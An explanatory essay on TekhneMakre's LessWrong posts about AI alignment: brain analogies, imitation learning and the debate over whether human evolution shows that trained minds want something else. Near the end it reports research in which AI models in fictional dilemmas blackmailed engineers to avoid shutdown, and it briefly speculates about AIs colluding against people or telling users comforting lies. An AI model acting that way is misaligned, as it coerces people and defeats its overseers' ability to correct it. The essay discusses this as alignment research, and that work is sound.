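# TekhneMakre on how minds are built and why AI alignment is hard

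## What has TekhneMakre written about AI?

TekhneMakre is the pseudonym of a writer on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where people have argued for years about the dangers of advanced AI. LessWrong is the older and broader site, and its stated purpose is to help people reason better and act more effectively. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is best known for warning that AI could kill everyone. According to the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, he started LessWrong in March 2009 with essays from Overcoming Bias, a group blog launched in November 2006 with him and Robin Hanson as its main authors. The Alignment Forum is for AI safety research, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Many people on both sites write under pseudonyms, so readers have to judge their arguments without knowing their credentials, and can judge TekhneMakre only by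 the posts and comments.

Most of TekhneMakre's posts on AI discuss it by way of minds that already exist. Two give versions of the same argument about the human brain, one is about human evolution, and one is about AI systems that learn by copying people. TekhneMakre has also posted a link to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky and written a post about what makes each person unique. The opening of that post is about two people called Amanda and Fred and doesn't mention AI.

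### Alignment, general intelligence and the brain

The later of the two brain posts begins, "The problem of aligning superhuman AGI is very difficult." Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. For example, if a hospital asks a system to shorten its waiting list, the system could remove every patient who misses a phone call, which would shorten the list without giving the hospital what it wanted.

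*Position Paper* (2025), on what people should expect from AGI agents, attributes part of the difficulty of alignment to turning an abstract aim into a concrete task that a computer can carry out. Designers have to constrain both the agent's goals and its behaviour, and they try to do so by aligning its values with human ones. The paper settles for "bounded alignment", which means that nearly everyone who interacts with the agent or is affected by it finds its behaviour acceptable nearly all the time, even when some other behaviour would have been better. It compares such an agent to well-behaved humans and trained animals. That seems a sensible standard for a system about as capable as the people around it. It is less obviously enough for a superhuman system, because people can restrain an animal that misbehaves but may not be able to restrain a system more capable than they are.

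Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and reason across the whole range of tasks that humans can do. A single AGI system could draft a contract, find the fault in a boiler and learn a new card game. Narrow AI is strong at one kind of task and has no general ability, so a program that only plays Go cannot book a train ticket. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates*, dates narrow AI's run of successes from around 2015 and cites systems that win at Go, play computer games or recognise images and speech better than any human.

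TekhneMakre uses both terms in listing what researchers could study at the time of writing. They had superhuman narrow intelligences and human-level general ones, but no superhuman general intelligence, which is what they would have to align. The human-level general intelligences are presumably people, which explains why TekhneMakre discusses the brain in a post about AI.

The neocortex is the outer layer of the mammalian brain and does much of its learning, prediction and planning. *Inner alignment in the brain*, a post on what the brain can teach us about building AGI safely, credits the neocortex with essentially all the intelligent things that humans do. For example, the neocortex does most of the learning and planning when someone gets to know the streets of a new city and works out a route to the bakery, but the hunger that prompted the trip originates deeper in the brain.

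Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, bases his account of the brain on a division of this kind, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarizes. The learning subsystem acquires its knowledge during the animal's lifetime, much as an artificial neural network starts with random internal settings and adjusts them in training. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape the learning.

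TekhneMakre's two posts respond to the idea that part of the brain's neocortex is already something like a "mostly-aligned" tool-like AI, a system that serves another system's goals and has none of its own. The second post is a rewrite of the first. TekhneMakre later added a note at the top of the first saying "for reasons I still don't understand, people dislike this post" and sent readers to the rewrite, which readers had liked better.

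### Learning by imitation

Imitation learning trains an AI to reproduce what a person does, using recorded examples. To build a translation system this way, engineers collect sentences and their human translations, have the system produce its own translations, and adjust it wherever they differ from the human ones. Arbital's *How common is imitation?* argues that this is a dominant way of training machine learning systems, although few researchers describe their work as imitation. For example, object recognition systems copy the people who label pictures, and voice transcription systems copy human transcribers.

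Some researchers think a copy of a person would be safe to build. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) go through six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator would put humanity at risk of extinction, two of them Yudkowsky's, and explain why they think each one is wrong. TekhneMakre describes their own post on imitation learning as off-the-cuff and "maybe nothing new", and a search had already turned up an earlier post with basically the same idea.

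### A podcast link and a post about persons

TekhneMakre's post *EconTalk podcast* consists almost entirely of links and a quotation. It links to a video of Russ Roberts interviewing Yudkowsky on EconTalk and quotes the programme's description, which says Yudkowsky insists that everyone on earth will die once AI becomes smarter than people. It also links to a transcript, marked "(partial?)". The episode, *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI*, came out on 8 May 2023, so the post dates from then or later. TekhneMakre presumably thought the interview worth hearing, but the post doesn't show whether they agree with Yudkowsky's prediction.

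One reader replied that the EconTalk interview was among Yudkowsky's better recent ones, but that the show's usual audience had given it a mixed reception at best. Many of those listeners had not read the Sequences, the long series of essays around which the LessWrong community formed, and the reader doubted that an hour was enough to cover what they had missed. The reader suggested borrowing WIRED magazine's format, in which an expert explains one subject at five levels of difficulty.

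TekhneMakre's post about persons begins "Each person is special" and gives Amanda and Fred as examples, each in a class of their own. TekhneMakre then lists some of Amanda's many properties, including where she came from, what she looks like, what she habitually does, what she knows and does not know, and what her plans are.

Taken literally, a class of one's own has exactly one member. Amanda could share most of the properties on the list with somebody else. Other people come from her town, and some of them may have her habits or know what she knows. To pick her out by description, a speaker has to keep adding properties until nobody else fits. That may well work in practice, but a perfect double of Amanda would also fit the description, and her friends would still want to know which of the two was Amanda. If they are right to ask, there is more to being Amanda than fitting a description.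 Someone who disagrees can answer that the list was just too short, since the double would be standing in a different place and would have a different past. TekhneMakre's opening mentions both the one-member class and the long list of properties, but does not yet say which of these makes Amanda special.

### Fitness, and an argument in the comments

TekhneMakre's post on evolution discusses the argument that evolution shaped humans under pressure to maximise inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), but that humans do not try to maximise it. IGF is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through its effect on relatives who share them. A child carries half of its mother's genes, and a niece carries on average a quarter of her aunt's. A childless woman whose help allows her sister to raise two extra daughters therefore adds as much to her own IGF, on average, as if she had had one child.

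TekhneMakre has also argued about IGF in other people's threads. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, So8res (2022), the alignment researcher Nate Soares, argued that people regularly trade IGF off against other things they value, such as art and fine food. TekhneMakre wrote seven of the post's 46 comments, and in the first gives sperm banks as an obvious case of people failing to maximise their fitness.

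Several of the others concern what IGF means. The commenter "the gears to ascension" held that a man who merely donates sperm reduces the fitness of the population. On this view, humans share nearly all their genes, so an organism that wants its genes to last should look after the survival of the whole cooperating group. TekhneMakre replied that this is a different quantity from IGF. Evolution selects for genes that increase their frequency in the gene pool, and "That's all it does." Strictly, then, IGF is relative. Counting a person's descendants, plus those of relatives weighted by how closely related they are, is a reasonable approximation, but it becomes less accurate the more the person's actions can change the total population size.

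Suppose a gene has 10 copies in a pool of 100, and the next generation has 15 copies in a pool of 200. The gene has gained by a simple count of copies, but it has lost by TekhneMakre's stricter measure, its share of the pool, which has fallen from 10 per cent to 7.5. The two measures agree for nearly everyone, because one person's choices hardly affect the size of the human population.

Another commenter, Kenoubi, pointed out a gap in this argument. If only relative frequency matters, the size of the pool is irrelevant even when it is zero, yet a gene that drives its species extinct will be in no living thing. TekhneMakre granted the point but replied that complex mechanisms such as brains are built "very nearly entirely" by the process that depends on relative frequencies. That seems right about how brains came to exist. Extinction removes whole species at once, so it is hard to see how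 it could build an organ as intricate as a brain through many small improvements. Kenoubi's objection still holds for explaining which organisms are alive today. TekhneMakre was "totally with" the gears to ascension on pursuing the group's long-run survival instead of selfish genetic success, but they disagreed about whether evolution selects for group survival.

In the same thread TekhneMakre admitted to having no good theory of human values, but offered "another piece of the puzzle", the cognitive miser, which is psychology's term for the tendency to avoid effortful thought. Thinking uses an organism's resources, so evolution should produce organisms whose built-in guidance takes them as far as possible towards behaviour that raises IGF, with as little computation on the spot as possible. For example, an animal that follows the smell of ripe fruit doesn't need to work out how the meal will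 affect its descendants. TekhneMakre extends the point to values, which people would leave in separate pieces for as long as they can get away with it. The suggestion is brief and comes without evidence, but it would help explain why people's aims so often don't form a single consistent goal.

The last of the seven comments has little to do with genes and concerns what kind of people shape the world. Alex Flint had observed that people who mistakenly believe they are pursuing one thing, such as money, can partly make it true over a lifetime. Ben Pace replied that the people who shape the world have often become optimisers, meaning people who direct everything they do towards one goal. TekhneMakre was not convinced, suggesting that ideas may do most to shape the world and that the people who generate them seem mostly to explore, trying things whose payoff nobody knows yet. An optimiser, at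 least on the surface, looks more like someone who exploits what already works.

TekhneMakre thought Pace's position could be defended on the grounds that a true optimiser would also explore a great deal, but doubted whether individual people fit that description. People who produce new ideas may be taking part in a broader optimiser without being optimisers themselves, though someone would have to explain how. Pace's wording suggested a figure like Napoleon. TekhneMakre found it plausible that such figures shape the world, but distinguished this from the view that ideas shape it. TekhneMakre also raised the possibility that "low-level emergent social forces" are responsible, in which case neither conquerors nor thinkers would deserve much of the credit.

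## Can human brains show how to align a stronger mind?

*Interpersonal alignment intuitions*, the later of TekhneMakre's two brain posts, begins "Let's try this again" because readers had disliked the first attempt. It argues from the fact that there was no superhuman general intelligence to study. A bridge engineer can load a small bridge until it breaks before building a large one, but anyone who wanted evidence about aligning a general intelligence had to start with people, who are not much stronger than whoever is trying to influence them.

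Both posts then take up an idea TekhneMakre links to, that the neocortex is a mostly aligned, tool-like AI serving the older brain that "some prior ancestor species" had. On this picture, an ancestor had a simpler brain that made it look for food and run from predators. Its descendants kept much of that brain and grew a far more capable organ alongside it, which still mostly achieves the older parts' goals. *The male AI alignment solution*, the disliked first version, distinguishes this idea from the claim that brains are AIs partly aligned with evolution. The older brain can send the neocortex signals all day, whereas evolution only sorts genes over many generations. TekhneMakre suggests that "maybe" people could learn something about alignment from how older brain structures command and train newer ones.

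TekhneMakre's endorsement goes little further than that "maybe". TekhneMakre gives no evidence for the idea and draws no particular lesson from it before moving on to a second analogy, between people.

The idea closely resembles one that readers debated under *The AI alignment problem has already been solved*, a LessWrong post that compares the "monkey brain" and the cortex to people and an AI. TekhneMakre may have found it there. Some readers thought the comparison gave the monkey brain too much credit. One pointed out that evolution, not the monkey brain, created the cortex. Another noted that our ancestors never deliberately tried to become intelligent, so they left no textbook about what worked. The same reader added that evolution changes brains slowly, so rare failures have time to show up before a change spreads, and that competition between AI developers probably keeps them from moving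 that slowly.

These objections narrow the analogy, but I don't think they destroy it.

The older brain structures may train the cortex during each person's life, even though they did not design it, and training is also a large part of what AI developers do.

### How the older brain could train the newer one

In *My computational framework for the brain*, Byrnes describes how that training might work. He doesn't claim to prove it, and has since corrected parts of it. In his account, the neocortex, with some helper regions, learns by trying out many small models of the world and keeping those that both predict what happens next and predict more reward. For example, a hungry child keeps the thought "open the fridge" because the fridge does open and usually has yoghurt in it.

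The reward comes from the steering subsystem (chiefly the brainstem and hypothalamus), which Byrnes here calls the subcortex. He traces all the useful things people dependably do with their minds, such as making friends or enjoying a meal, to reward calculations built into that subsystem.

The difficulty is that only the neocortex understands the world. Byrnes imagines someone who has lost a big bet and can't repay a loan shark. The subcortex ought to send a negative reward, but it has no concept of a bet, a debt or a loan shark.

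Byrnes thinks the subcortex manages this in two ways. It has its own crude sensory system, which recognises a short list of things such as faces, spiders, sweet tastes and steep drops. If it rewards the neocortex whenever a face is in view, a baby will look for faces and learn a lot about them. The subcortex can also detect some of the neocortex's outputs, including signals that accompany memory and imagination. If the neocortex has learned to send a slight cringe command when pain is coming, imagining the loan shark's visit would also produce a slight cringe, and the subcortex could respond to that without any concept of debt. Byrnes later decided that his account of how the cringe is learned was probably not quite right.

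If something like this account is correct, every human brain contains a simple system that steers a much cleverer one. People would have to do the same with a superhuman AI, which makes the brain a more useful example than its human-level intelligence would suggest. According to Byrnes, researchers understand the steering system less well than the system it steers, partly because it contains many separate circuits and partly because fewer people study it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, lists how brains balance competing sources of reward among the poorly understood questions that matter most for AI safety.

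The neocortex seems less "tool-like" in Byrnes's model, which places people's goals and plans there, even though the rewards that shape them come from elsewhere. He once liked the idea of building something like a neocortex with no reward channel, which would make predictions without having goals. He became less keen partly because he came to doubt that it could be very competent. Solving a hard problem means breaking it down and giving up on dead ends, and he thinks a mind learns to do this because some thoughts are rewarded more than others. If he is right, a neocortex without rewards might be a safer tool, but it would lack much of the ability that makes the human one worth copying.

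### Dinner and a fast

A woman gets hungry on her way home from work. Her hypothalamus registers that she needs food, and the thought of eating becomes more rewarding. Her neocortex supplies everything else, including the memory that the lentils in her cupboard take forty minutes and that the noodle bar on the corner is open until nine. She goes to the noodle bar. The older parts of her brain could not have found it, but her neocortex has met the need they registered, so "mostly aligned" with them seems a fair description of it. It is only "mostly" aligned because on some nights she picks something tasty that does her little good.

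The next month she keeps a religious fast until sunset. She is just as hungry at midday, but she walks past the noodle bar. It looks as though the neocortex has stopped serving the older brain and is pursuing a goal of its own.

A commenter on *The AI alignment problem has already been solved* would disagree, and refers readers to a later post by Byrnes on the subject. The commenter thinks all motivations, noble and base, come from the subcortex. The thought "I am doing my homework" can be rewarding even if the homework isn't, while the thought "I am eating sweets" is not rewarding even though eating them is. By the same reasoning, the woman skips lunch because the thought of herself keeping the fast is more rewarding than the thought of noodles. Her subcortex supplies the reward for both thoughts, and her neocortex is still following it.

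So whether she is aligned at midday depends on what the neocortex is supposed to be aligned with. She is aligned with the reward signals that the older structures send, but not with what an ancestor's brain would have pursued, since an ancestor that hungry would have eaten. TekhneMakre's phrase "prior ancestor species" suggests the second, stricter standard. An AI developer would also have reason to prefer it, because a system could meet the looser standard by earning all its rewards without doing what the rewards were for, and such a system would be of little use to anyone.

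### Judging another person's intentions

The second analogy in *The male AI alignment solution* is courtship. Human children depend on adults for a very long time. TekhneMakre argues that ancestral women needed men's loyalty to provide that much care, so before mating they had to work out whether a man was capable, trustworthy and on their side. Their judgement had to remain correct over the years and in surprising circumstances. It also had to produce few false positives, because trusting the wrong man meant raising children without devoted support. TekhneMakre calls this a "somewhat cartoon picture" and ends by asking women what they can say about finding out men's fundamental intentions.

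High precision is hard to get because it depends on the candidates as well as the judge. Suppose a test passes 95 per cent of trustworthy candidates and 5 per cent of untrustworthy ones. If half of all candidates are trustworthy, 95 per cent of those who pass are trustworthy. If only one in twenty is trustworthy, that share falls to half. People usually have some idea of how common disloyalty is among the people they meet, but nobody knows how common it will be among future AGIs, so a test with a good record on people could do much worse on AGIs.

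The post stood at −29 karma after 17 votes when one reader voted it up out of sympathy. Its most direct critic in the comments said it read as obvious sexism, because it made confident generalisations from a tentative evolutionary theory and treated women as alien intelligences, even though women work out men's intentions exactly as they work out other women's. TekhneMakre replied that the analogy rested on incentives and on one general intelligence trying to align another, not on any difference between men's and women's minds. Ruby, another commenter, argued that people should be free to discuss whether such a model is accurate without being voted down for its social implications. A commenter called "the gears to ascension" answered that the model's inaccuracy was part of what made it sexist.

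Several readers asked what men and women added to the analogy, since everyone sometimes has to judge people who share some of their goals and have reasons to lie. TekhneMakre said that courtship was the strongest case they could think of, and asked for others with comparable pressure. A spy's handler, whose life may depend on an informant's loyalty, is under at least as much pressure, though very few people have done that job. TekhneMakre also cited research finding that women are on average more interested in people, and inferred that they would know more about them. This inference is weak, because someone can be very interested in people and still be a poor judge of who is lying. One commenter thought that talking to most women would show they had no special skill at reading men.

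TekhneMakre found the rewrite less interesting because it removes the evolutionary psychology. The argument loses little, though, since a good judgement has to meet the same requirements whoever makes it.

One reader raised a different objection, which applies to both versions. A suspected liar is still human, has limited information and strength, needs to eat, and fears death. A superhuman AI might have none of these limits. TekhneMakre agreed that people are a much easier case, but defended starting there as a common tactic for problems that seem impossible. The tactic is reasonable as long as the easier problem shares what makes the hard one hard. Judging a person involves possible deception by another general intelligence, but the deceiver is no cleverer than the judge.

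### Copying a person

A more direct way to use people is to train an AI on what they do, which is the subject of TekhneMakre's post on imitation learning. TekhneMakre credits an earlier post, found while checking Nanda's posts, and recommends it for its pointers to tools. Nanda is presumably Neel Nanda, who researches interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained AI systems.

Imitation is attractive for alignment because nobody has to write down what people value. If a careful nurse checks every dose twice, a system trained on recordings of the nurse should also check twice, even if its designers never thought to tell it to. Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are probably safe depends on the imitators staying close to the people they copy.

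A recording of what someone did may not show why they did it. Suppose a system learns to order meals by copying the woman from the noodle bar. Her records show no lunches during the month of the fast, and the system can reproduce that without feeling hunger or holding her beliefs. The difference appears when something new happens, such as a doctor telling her to eat at midday. She would weigh the advice against her reasons for fasting, while the system has only her past orders to use. More data would help, especially if it included people's explanations of their decisions, but it would never cover every situation.

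### From people to stronger minds

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who both work on alignment, made a broader case for learning from people in 2022. Turner discusses an Arbital article on how to build an AI that maximises the amount of diamond in the world. The article moves quickly to AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent. Turner points out that some people already care about diamonds. Genes and experience made them that way, so there must be an explanation to find, whereas nobody knows whether AIXI could be made to care about diamonds at all. Turner also expects the first AGI to form its values much more as a person does during a lifetime than as AIXI would.

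One reader compared this to saying that nuclear forces are an untapped source of energy, which is true but doesn't tell anyone how to tap it. Another doubted that anybody values diamonds for their chemistry rather than their price and prestige. That objection to the example is fair, but the argument works equally well with someone who loves their dog.

The commenter tailcalled objected that whatever aligns people may not scale to a much stronger mind. People are roughly equal in power, which may be much of what keeps them decent to one another, and they treat far weaker animals a good deal worse. A person who had grown up able to settle any conflict by destroying the other side would probably not be very aligned. Pope replied that no bird can lift a ton, but aircraft that rely on the same aerodynamics can. He thinks researchers can't rule out that the process would work in an AI until they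 know in detail why some people come to care about others, or about animals. That is right, but without that knowledge they also can't conclude that it would work. Tailcalled answered that many people had already thought about the mechanisms and concluded that the ones they could think of were unlikely to scale.

Pope also found it encouraging that people differ so much in kindness. Picking the most aligned person out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of selection, because each bit halves the field and halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one person. Pope reasoned that if so little selection finds someone much kinder than average, the processes that produce kindness must have room for improvement.

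Further selection may help disappointingly little, though. If alignment followed a bell curve, as height roughly does, the best of 1,000 people would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. The best of a million would take 20 bits of selection to find and would be only about 4.9 above. Designers could perhaps do better by changing the process that produces the candidates than by selecting among them, but they would still need to recognise the most aligned one. A skilled deceiver could look like that candidate, so TekhneMakre's question of how anyone finds out another mind's real intentions applies here too.

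Another reader argued that human values seem stable only because people are limited, and that these values would change if people could rewrite themselves and become more intelligent. Appetite-suppressing drugs are a mild example, since they let the woman from the noodle bar decide, using her neocortex, to turn down the hunger signal that is supposed to steer it. A mind with full access to its own workings could make far more changes of this kind.

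TekhneMakre's premise about the available minds has also become dated. The premise is that they are either narrow and superhuman or general and human-level. This division fits the single scale of intelligence described in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, which places narrow AI below people and AGI at about their level. By late 2026 AI systems had proved major open theorems, and general-purpose models could also write software and hold a conversation. Such systems are too broad to be called narrow, and in parts of mathematics they have surpassed what people had done. Researchers can copy them, retrain them and inspect their inner workings, which they cannot do with a living brain. Researchers therefore depend less on human examples than they did when TekhneMakre wrote, although they still cannot study a mind that is stronger than people at everything.

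Byrnes doubts that experience with weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. In *My AGI safety research*, he says that developers who see a system misbehave usually turn it off, try to fix the problem and run it again. He expects this loop to eventually fail in a catastrophically dangerous way. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he predicts that, without a conceptual breakthrough, future AI will pursue its goals with no concern for whether people live or die. He therefore wants researchers to work out the brain's steering algorithms before its learning algorithms. If they found that nothing could keep a brain-like AGI under human control, they could argue against building it while the learning half was unfinished.

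## Does human evolution show that a trained mind will want something else?

TekhneMakre's October 2023 post *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* turns from the brain to evolution, the process that built it. The post is a written dialogue with Jacob Cannell, who posts on LessWrong as jacob_cannell. The two had already argued about the subject in the comments on one of Cannell's posts.

The argument TekhneMakre discusses starts from the premise that evolution selected human ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness. That process produced general intelligence, yet humans do not try to maximise that fitness. So a process can select hard for one thing and still produce an intelligent mind that wants another. AI developers therefore should not assume that a system will want whatever they trained it for.

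TekhneMakre quotes Nate Soares's version of the evolution argument. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not have reasoned about their genes. Humans can, but they never switched to eating and having sex for the sake of inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), and they even invented condoms. Soares expects AI to go through a similar change, which he calls the "sharp left turn". A system's abilities will leap ahead, and the good behaviour its developers had seen will turn out to be shallow.

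TekhneMakre defends this argument but amends its first premise. People often describe humans as misaligned with evolution's "utility function", a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. TekhneMakre had not objected to that description, but decided during the dialogue that evolution has no such ranking in the sense that matters, because it doesn't plan and has no goals for the distant future. Similarly, a program that searches for fast chip layouts reliably finds them but has no aims for the rest of the world.

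TekhneMakre therefore proposes the term "selection-misalignment" for cases where a powerful selection process selects for X and produces a general, planning mind that pursues Y, which doesn't look like X. "Values-misalignment" occurs when one agent makes another that tramples the first one's goals. Humans are selection-misaligned with the evolution of their own lineage but can't be values-misaligned with it, because evolution isn't an agent.

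The amendment makes the comparison with AI more exact. A company may hope that its system will serve customers well for decades, but day to day its engineers keep a change if it improves a score. TekhneMakre compares evolution to that daily practice. With unlimited time for corrections, the engineers might eventually give the AI the company's real goals, just as evolution might eventually produce people who plan for IGF. The danger, TekhneMakre thinks, is that they could produce a very powerful AI before then.

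### Does the size of the population settle it?

Cannell thinks humans are an example of successful alignment. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he roughly measures evolution's utility by the number of gene copies, and gives humans a score more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. If intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, he would expect archaeologists to find ruined cities built by extinct intelligent species. They haven't found any, but that is weak evidence if humans are the only species that has ever been able to build cities.

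TekhneMakre again replied that selection works on a gene's share of the gene pool. Suppose 100 animals in a population of 1,000 carry a gene that gives them 5 per cent more offspring than the others, but the gene's presence cuts everyone's offspring by a tenth. If each animal would otherwise have replaced itself, the next generation has about 810 animals without the gene and 95 with it. The number of carriers has fallen, but their share has risen from 10 per cent to 10.4 per cent. TekhneMakre points out that such a gene will keep spreading even if it drives the species extinct.

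Cannell answered that selection among larger groups works against genes like this, and that humans have done well by any reasonable definition of fitness. TekhneMakre thinks that selection among groups is far weaker, and that Cannell picked an impressive result and then declared that evolution had been searching for it.

In the dialogue, Cannell defines B(W) as the value of the world W by the standards of human brains, and E(W) as its value by the standard of genetic fitness. He argues that people have spent about 10,000 years reshaping the world to raise B, and that E has risen enormously. He concludes that any mismatch between B and E must have had little effect.

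Cannell and TekhneMakre use different standards of failure. For Cannell, failure means extinction or something close to it, and humans have clearly avoided that. TekhneMakre compares how much IGF people have with how much they could have if they were trying to get it, and by that standard they do badly. Cannell's standard is more useful for judging whether a disaster has happened. But a high E doesn't show that anyone was aiming at E. A salesman who cares only about his commission can make his firm rich for years, but he will leave when a rival offers him more.

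TekhneMakre makes much the same point about technology, which gives people power that is useful for almost any goal. The population growth that came with it is therefore weak evidence of what people want. TekhneMakre also called that growth temporary, and Cannell objected that this assumed the failure it was supposed to prove. TekhneMakre replied that people's stated and felt intentions are evidence that already exists. That seems right, although this evidence is about what people want and doesn't show what will eventually happen to humanity.

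### Contraception

A couple have two children and then rely on the pill, though they know how genes work and could afford to raise two more. For most of human history, a desire for sex led to children fairly reliably, so there was little selection pressure for a separate desire for genetic success. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an earlier essay, describes hypothetical agents who care only about inclusive genetic fitness. Unlike the couple, these agents would have sex only to reproduce and wouldn't bother with sex that involved birth control.

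PashaKamyshev, a commenter on So8res's post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, suggested that some parents who stop at two children might still be serving their IGF, because they can give two a better start than four. This is unlikely in a rich country. If two children have two children each, their parents have four grandchildren. Four children would produce fewer grandchildren only if they averaged less than one child each. Another commenter, tailcalled, noted that modern societies are so safe that children need little extra investment to survive.

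Cannell points out that people have used some form of condom for at least 5,000 years, and suspects that they have always known some method of contraception. If so, humans have had time to evolve in response to contraception. But modern methods are much more reliable and far more people use them, so the old ones were a weaker test of what people want when they can choose.

Shoshannah Tekofsky, also commenting on the post, argued that evolution is still catching up. People who want children regardless of their sex drive will leave more descendants, so that desire should be more common in a few generations. Tailcalled agreed about the long run but replied that such people are a small minority today. This kind of selection also doesn't change what the couple want now, because it only affects who is born later.

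Tekofsky had also written a post arguing that some humans are fitness maximisers, and later marked it "deprecated". She counted people as optimisers if they did their best with the options they had, even if fear kept them from taking the best one. Other commenters meant something stricter. Ben Pace pointed out that a woman could have her eggs removed and pay other women to carry them, and guessed that a few women could have tens of thousands of children this way. Tekofsky thought the social backlash would make this unworkable for most rich women. But true maximisers would presumably look hard for ways round the backlash, and hardly anyone does.

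There are a few possible exceptions. Cannell mentions men who go to great lengths to donate sperm, some of whom commit serious crimes to do it. TekhneMakre accepts that the most prolific donors probably count, along with Genghis Khan and women who freely choose to have a dozen children, but thinks such people are very rare.

Sperm donation is weaker evidence about men who don't donate than TekhneMakre suggests. Martin Randall found that sperm banks accept only 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, and that their rules make it harder for donors to find a partner. TekhneMakre called these good points but said it "still feels like a slam dunk". Most men who don't donate probably couldn't, though few have tried to find out whether they could.

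Randall also distrusted what people say about their own motives, because people who were secretly maximising their IGF would have good reason to deny it, perhaps even to themselves. This weakens another of TekhneMakre's arguments, that TekhneMakre, and presumably others, would feel revulsion at a humanity made up only of copies of themselves. It does less to weaken the argument from contraception, which relies on what people do.

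### What follows for AI?

Besides claiming that people are not maximising IGF, Soares makes a stronger claim about AI. If an AI's goals included human good only in the way that human goals include IGF, he argues, the future would not be particularly good. Most parents would presumably still love their children if the children somehow no longer had genomes. Love and genes have gone together until now because nobody has had the power to separate them. Soares thinks an AI's goals could match human good in the same limited way and stop matching it once the AI had many more options.

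Alex Turner thought this argument proved too much. He imagined a copy of himself that also valued coffee at $40 a month, and asked whether the two would become misaligned once one of them gained great power. That seems unlikely, because the copy would still care about everything else Turner does. The danger of a mismatch must depend on what is missing, and an AI that lacked any concern for people's consent would be much more worrying than one that also valued coffee.

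Quintin Pope objects that evolution failed for reasons that don't apply to AI. No ancestor had the concept of IGF, so evolution could not have favoured brains that rewarded people for pursuing it. Evolution could change only how people learn and what they find rewarding, and each person's values formed later. Pope compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by changing the shape of its body before take-off. AI training adjusts the system's inner settings directly, and the system will presumably have a concept of human values during training.

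James Payor answered that the training method is blind too. It makes whatever small changes improve the results, and there is no separate compartment of values for it to adjust. He also thought that ancestral humans did have ideas close to IGF, such as having many descendants. If so, evolution could have made that idea dominate all others, but it didn't. Pope replied that those ideas were not IGF itself, and that people today are more likely to value them than IGF, as his account would predict.

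*The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, a chapter on evolutionary psychology, denies that organisms are "motivated to spread their genes", even when they appear to be. Part of the explanation may be that nobody can work out which of today's choices will leave the most descendants centuries from now. Hunger and affection are much easier to act on. AI developers can choose a goal that is easier to recognise, such as telling the truth, so evolution's failure to make humans want inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) may be a poor guide to how often developers will fail.

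Human evolution shows that a learning process that rewards X need not produce a mind that wants X, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophic failure is. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* made this point. They declined to give a probability of such a failure for learning systems in general, but guessed perhaps 50 per cent for the kind they expected AGI to use. They thought the example was useful mainly against people who believe such failures are impossible.

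In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope challenges the other half of Soares's prediction, the sudden leap in ability. He argues that human abilities took off for reasons specific to evolution. Most of what an animal learned died with it, until culture let people pass on much more of their knowledge. AI developers don't discard almost all of a system's learning between training steps, so they have no such barrier to remove.

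Cannell's optimism about AI depends on there being many AIs. Individual people vary widely in how much they care about reproducing, but the population as a whole has reproduced successfully, and he expects a population of AIs to average out similarly. A reader of *Are humans misaligned with evolution* asked about a single superintelligence that cared about people as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having descendants. Cannell would not call that a success, and compared it to one medieval person taking over the world by magic. He put the chance that the world would still do reasonably well by inclusive genetic fitness at 50 to 90 per cent.

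Averaging helps only if the AIs' faults differ. If 100 systems have independent faults of similar size, the average fault is about a tenth as large as a typical one, but if all 100 are copies of one model, the average is no smaller. Cannell expects selfish AIs to want different things and so to work against each other, but they could also make a deal that leaves people out.

### Values under reflection

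Randall complained that theories of human values explain too little. He said the theory that genes supply hundreds of small values could fit any behaviour, and the theory that people learn their values from a few basic rewards made few predictions. TekhneMakre replied by suggesting that people leave their values in separate pieces to save mental effort. This suggestion predicts that a mind that can think with little effort should leave fewer of its values in separate pieces.

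*Value systematization* describes how an agent might come to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, a man who keeps promises to his friends and never cheats his customers may decide that both are ways of respecting people, and then feel obligations to strangers too. The essay presents this as the most plausible way for an AGI to acquire wide-ranging goals that its developers never intended. The man's change looks like an improvement, but a system that decided all its rules were about keeping users satisfied might start telling them comforting lies.

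Reflection doesn't seem to bring people back to pursuing inclusive genetic fitness (IGF). TekhneMakre, for one, hopes for an end to the "regime" in which DNA copies increase. TekhneMakre expects AI to drift in a similar way from what it was trained to do, and thinks a system trained to imitate people would, once exceptionally good at it, be pursuing something other than imitation. TekhneMakre offers no evidence for this beyond the analogy with evolution.

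### Experiments on trained models

Researchers can now test part of the argument directly. Anthropic had found that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this in older models of Anthropic's Claude. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, a very different task, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

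The failed method looks like a small case of selection-misalignment, since the researchers selected for good behaviour and got a model that did better on one kind of test. The successful methods support Pope's argument, because they suggest that training can use ideas a model already has about good conduct, which evolution could not do with IGF.

The experiments don't show what a model would do if it could revise its own goals. A model that refuses to blackmail anyone would get the same score whether it cares about people or has learned a rule that it would drop after more thought. Researchers could test this more directly by letting a model choose the data for its own further training and checking over many rounds whether its successors still behave well.
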